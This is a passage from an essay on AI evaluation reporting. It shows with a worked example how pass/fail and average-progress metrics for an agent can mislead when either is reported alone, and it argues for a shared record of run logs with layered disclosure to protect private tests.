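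The case for the common record is the strongest, but the record has two limits. It cannot recover token probabilities that a company never disclosed. It also conflicts with private testing, because a model's full answers can reveal the questions. To address this, ISED proposes disclosing in layers, so that the public would get the method, settings and scores, while governments and designated evaluators could see more sensitive material under suitable controls. Other readers would have to trust the evaluators, as they do with NIST's hidden tests.

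### Two reports on one model

Suppose two teams test the same new agent on 40 tasks with ten steps each. One team reports only how many tasks the agent completed, which is zero for both it and its predecessor. The other reports only the average share of steps completed, which rose from 50% for the predecessor to 70% for the new agent. A reader of the first report would think nothing had changed, while a reader of the second might think the agent was almost ready for work.

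Both reports could be correct. If the agent has an independent 70% chance of completing each step, it has about a 3% chance (0.7^10) of completing a whole ten-step task, and it will fail all 40 tasks about a third of the time.

If the teams had to use a common pass-or-fail metric, both would report zero, and a planner would see no evidence of progress. If the common metric were average progress, both would report 70%, and a client would not learn that the agent had finished no tasks. Requiring both figures would inform the planner and the client, provided the teams had used tasks of similar difficulty.

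A common test would fix the tasks, the scaffold and the time limit, but let each team choose its own metric. Someone who found both reports could then combine them and learn that the agent had made progress without finishing any task. Someone who found only the progress report could not learn this, because an agent that completed 28 tasks and made no progress on the other 12 would also average 70%.

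With a common record, each team would publish the steps, outcome, settings and cost of every run, so a reader of either report could calculate both scores. The record would also show where the agent failed, which matters a great deal for forecasting. Perhaps every run stopped at the eighth of the ten steps because the agent could not log in to a particular system. If a later model could log in, and the last two steps were easy, it might suddenly complete nearly all 40 tasks. But if the failures were scattered evenly over the ten steps, raising the success rate at each step from 70% to 80% would lead to only about four completed tasks. The pass/fail score is zero and the average progress is 70% in both cases, so requiring both metrics would still not let a planner tell them apart.
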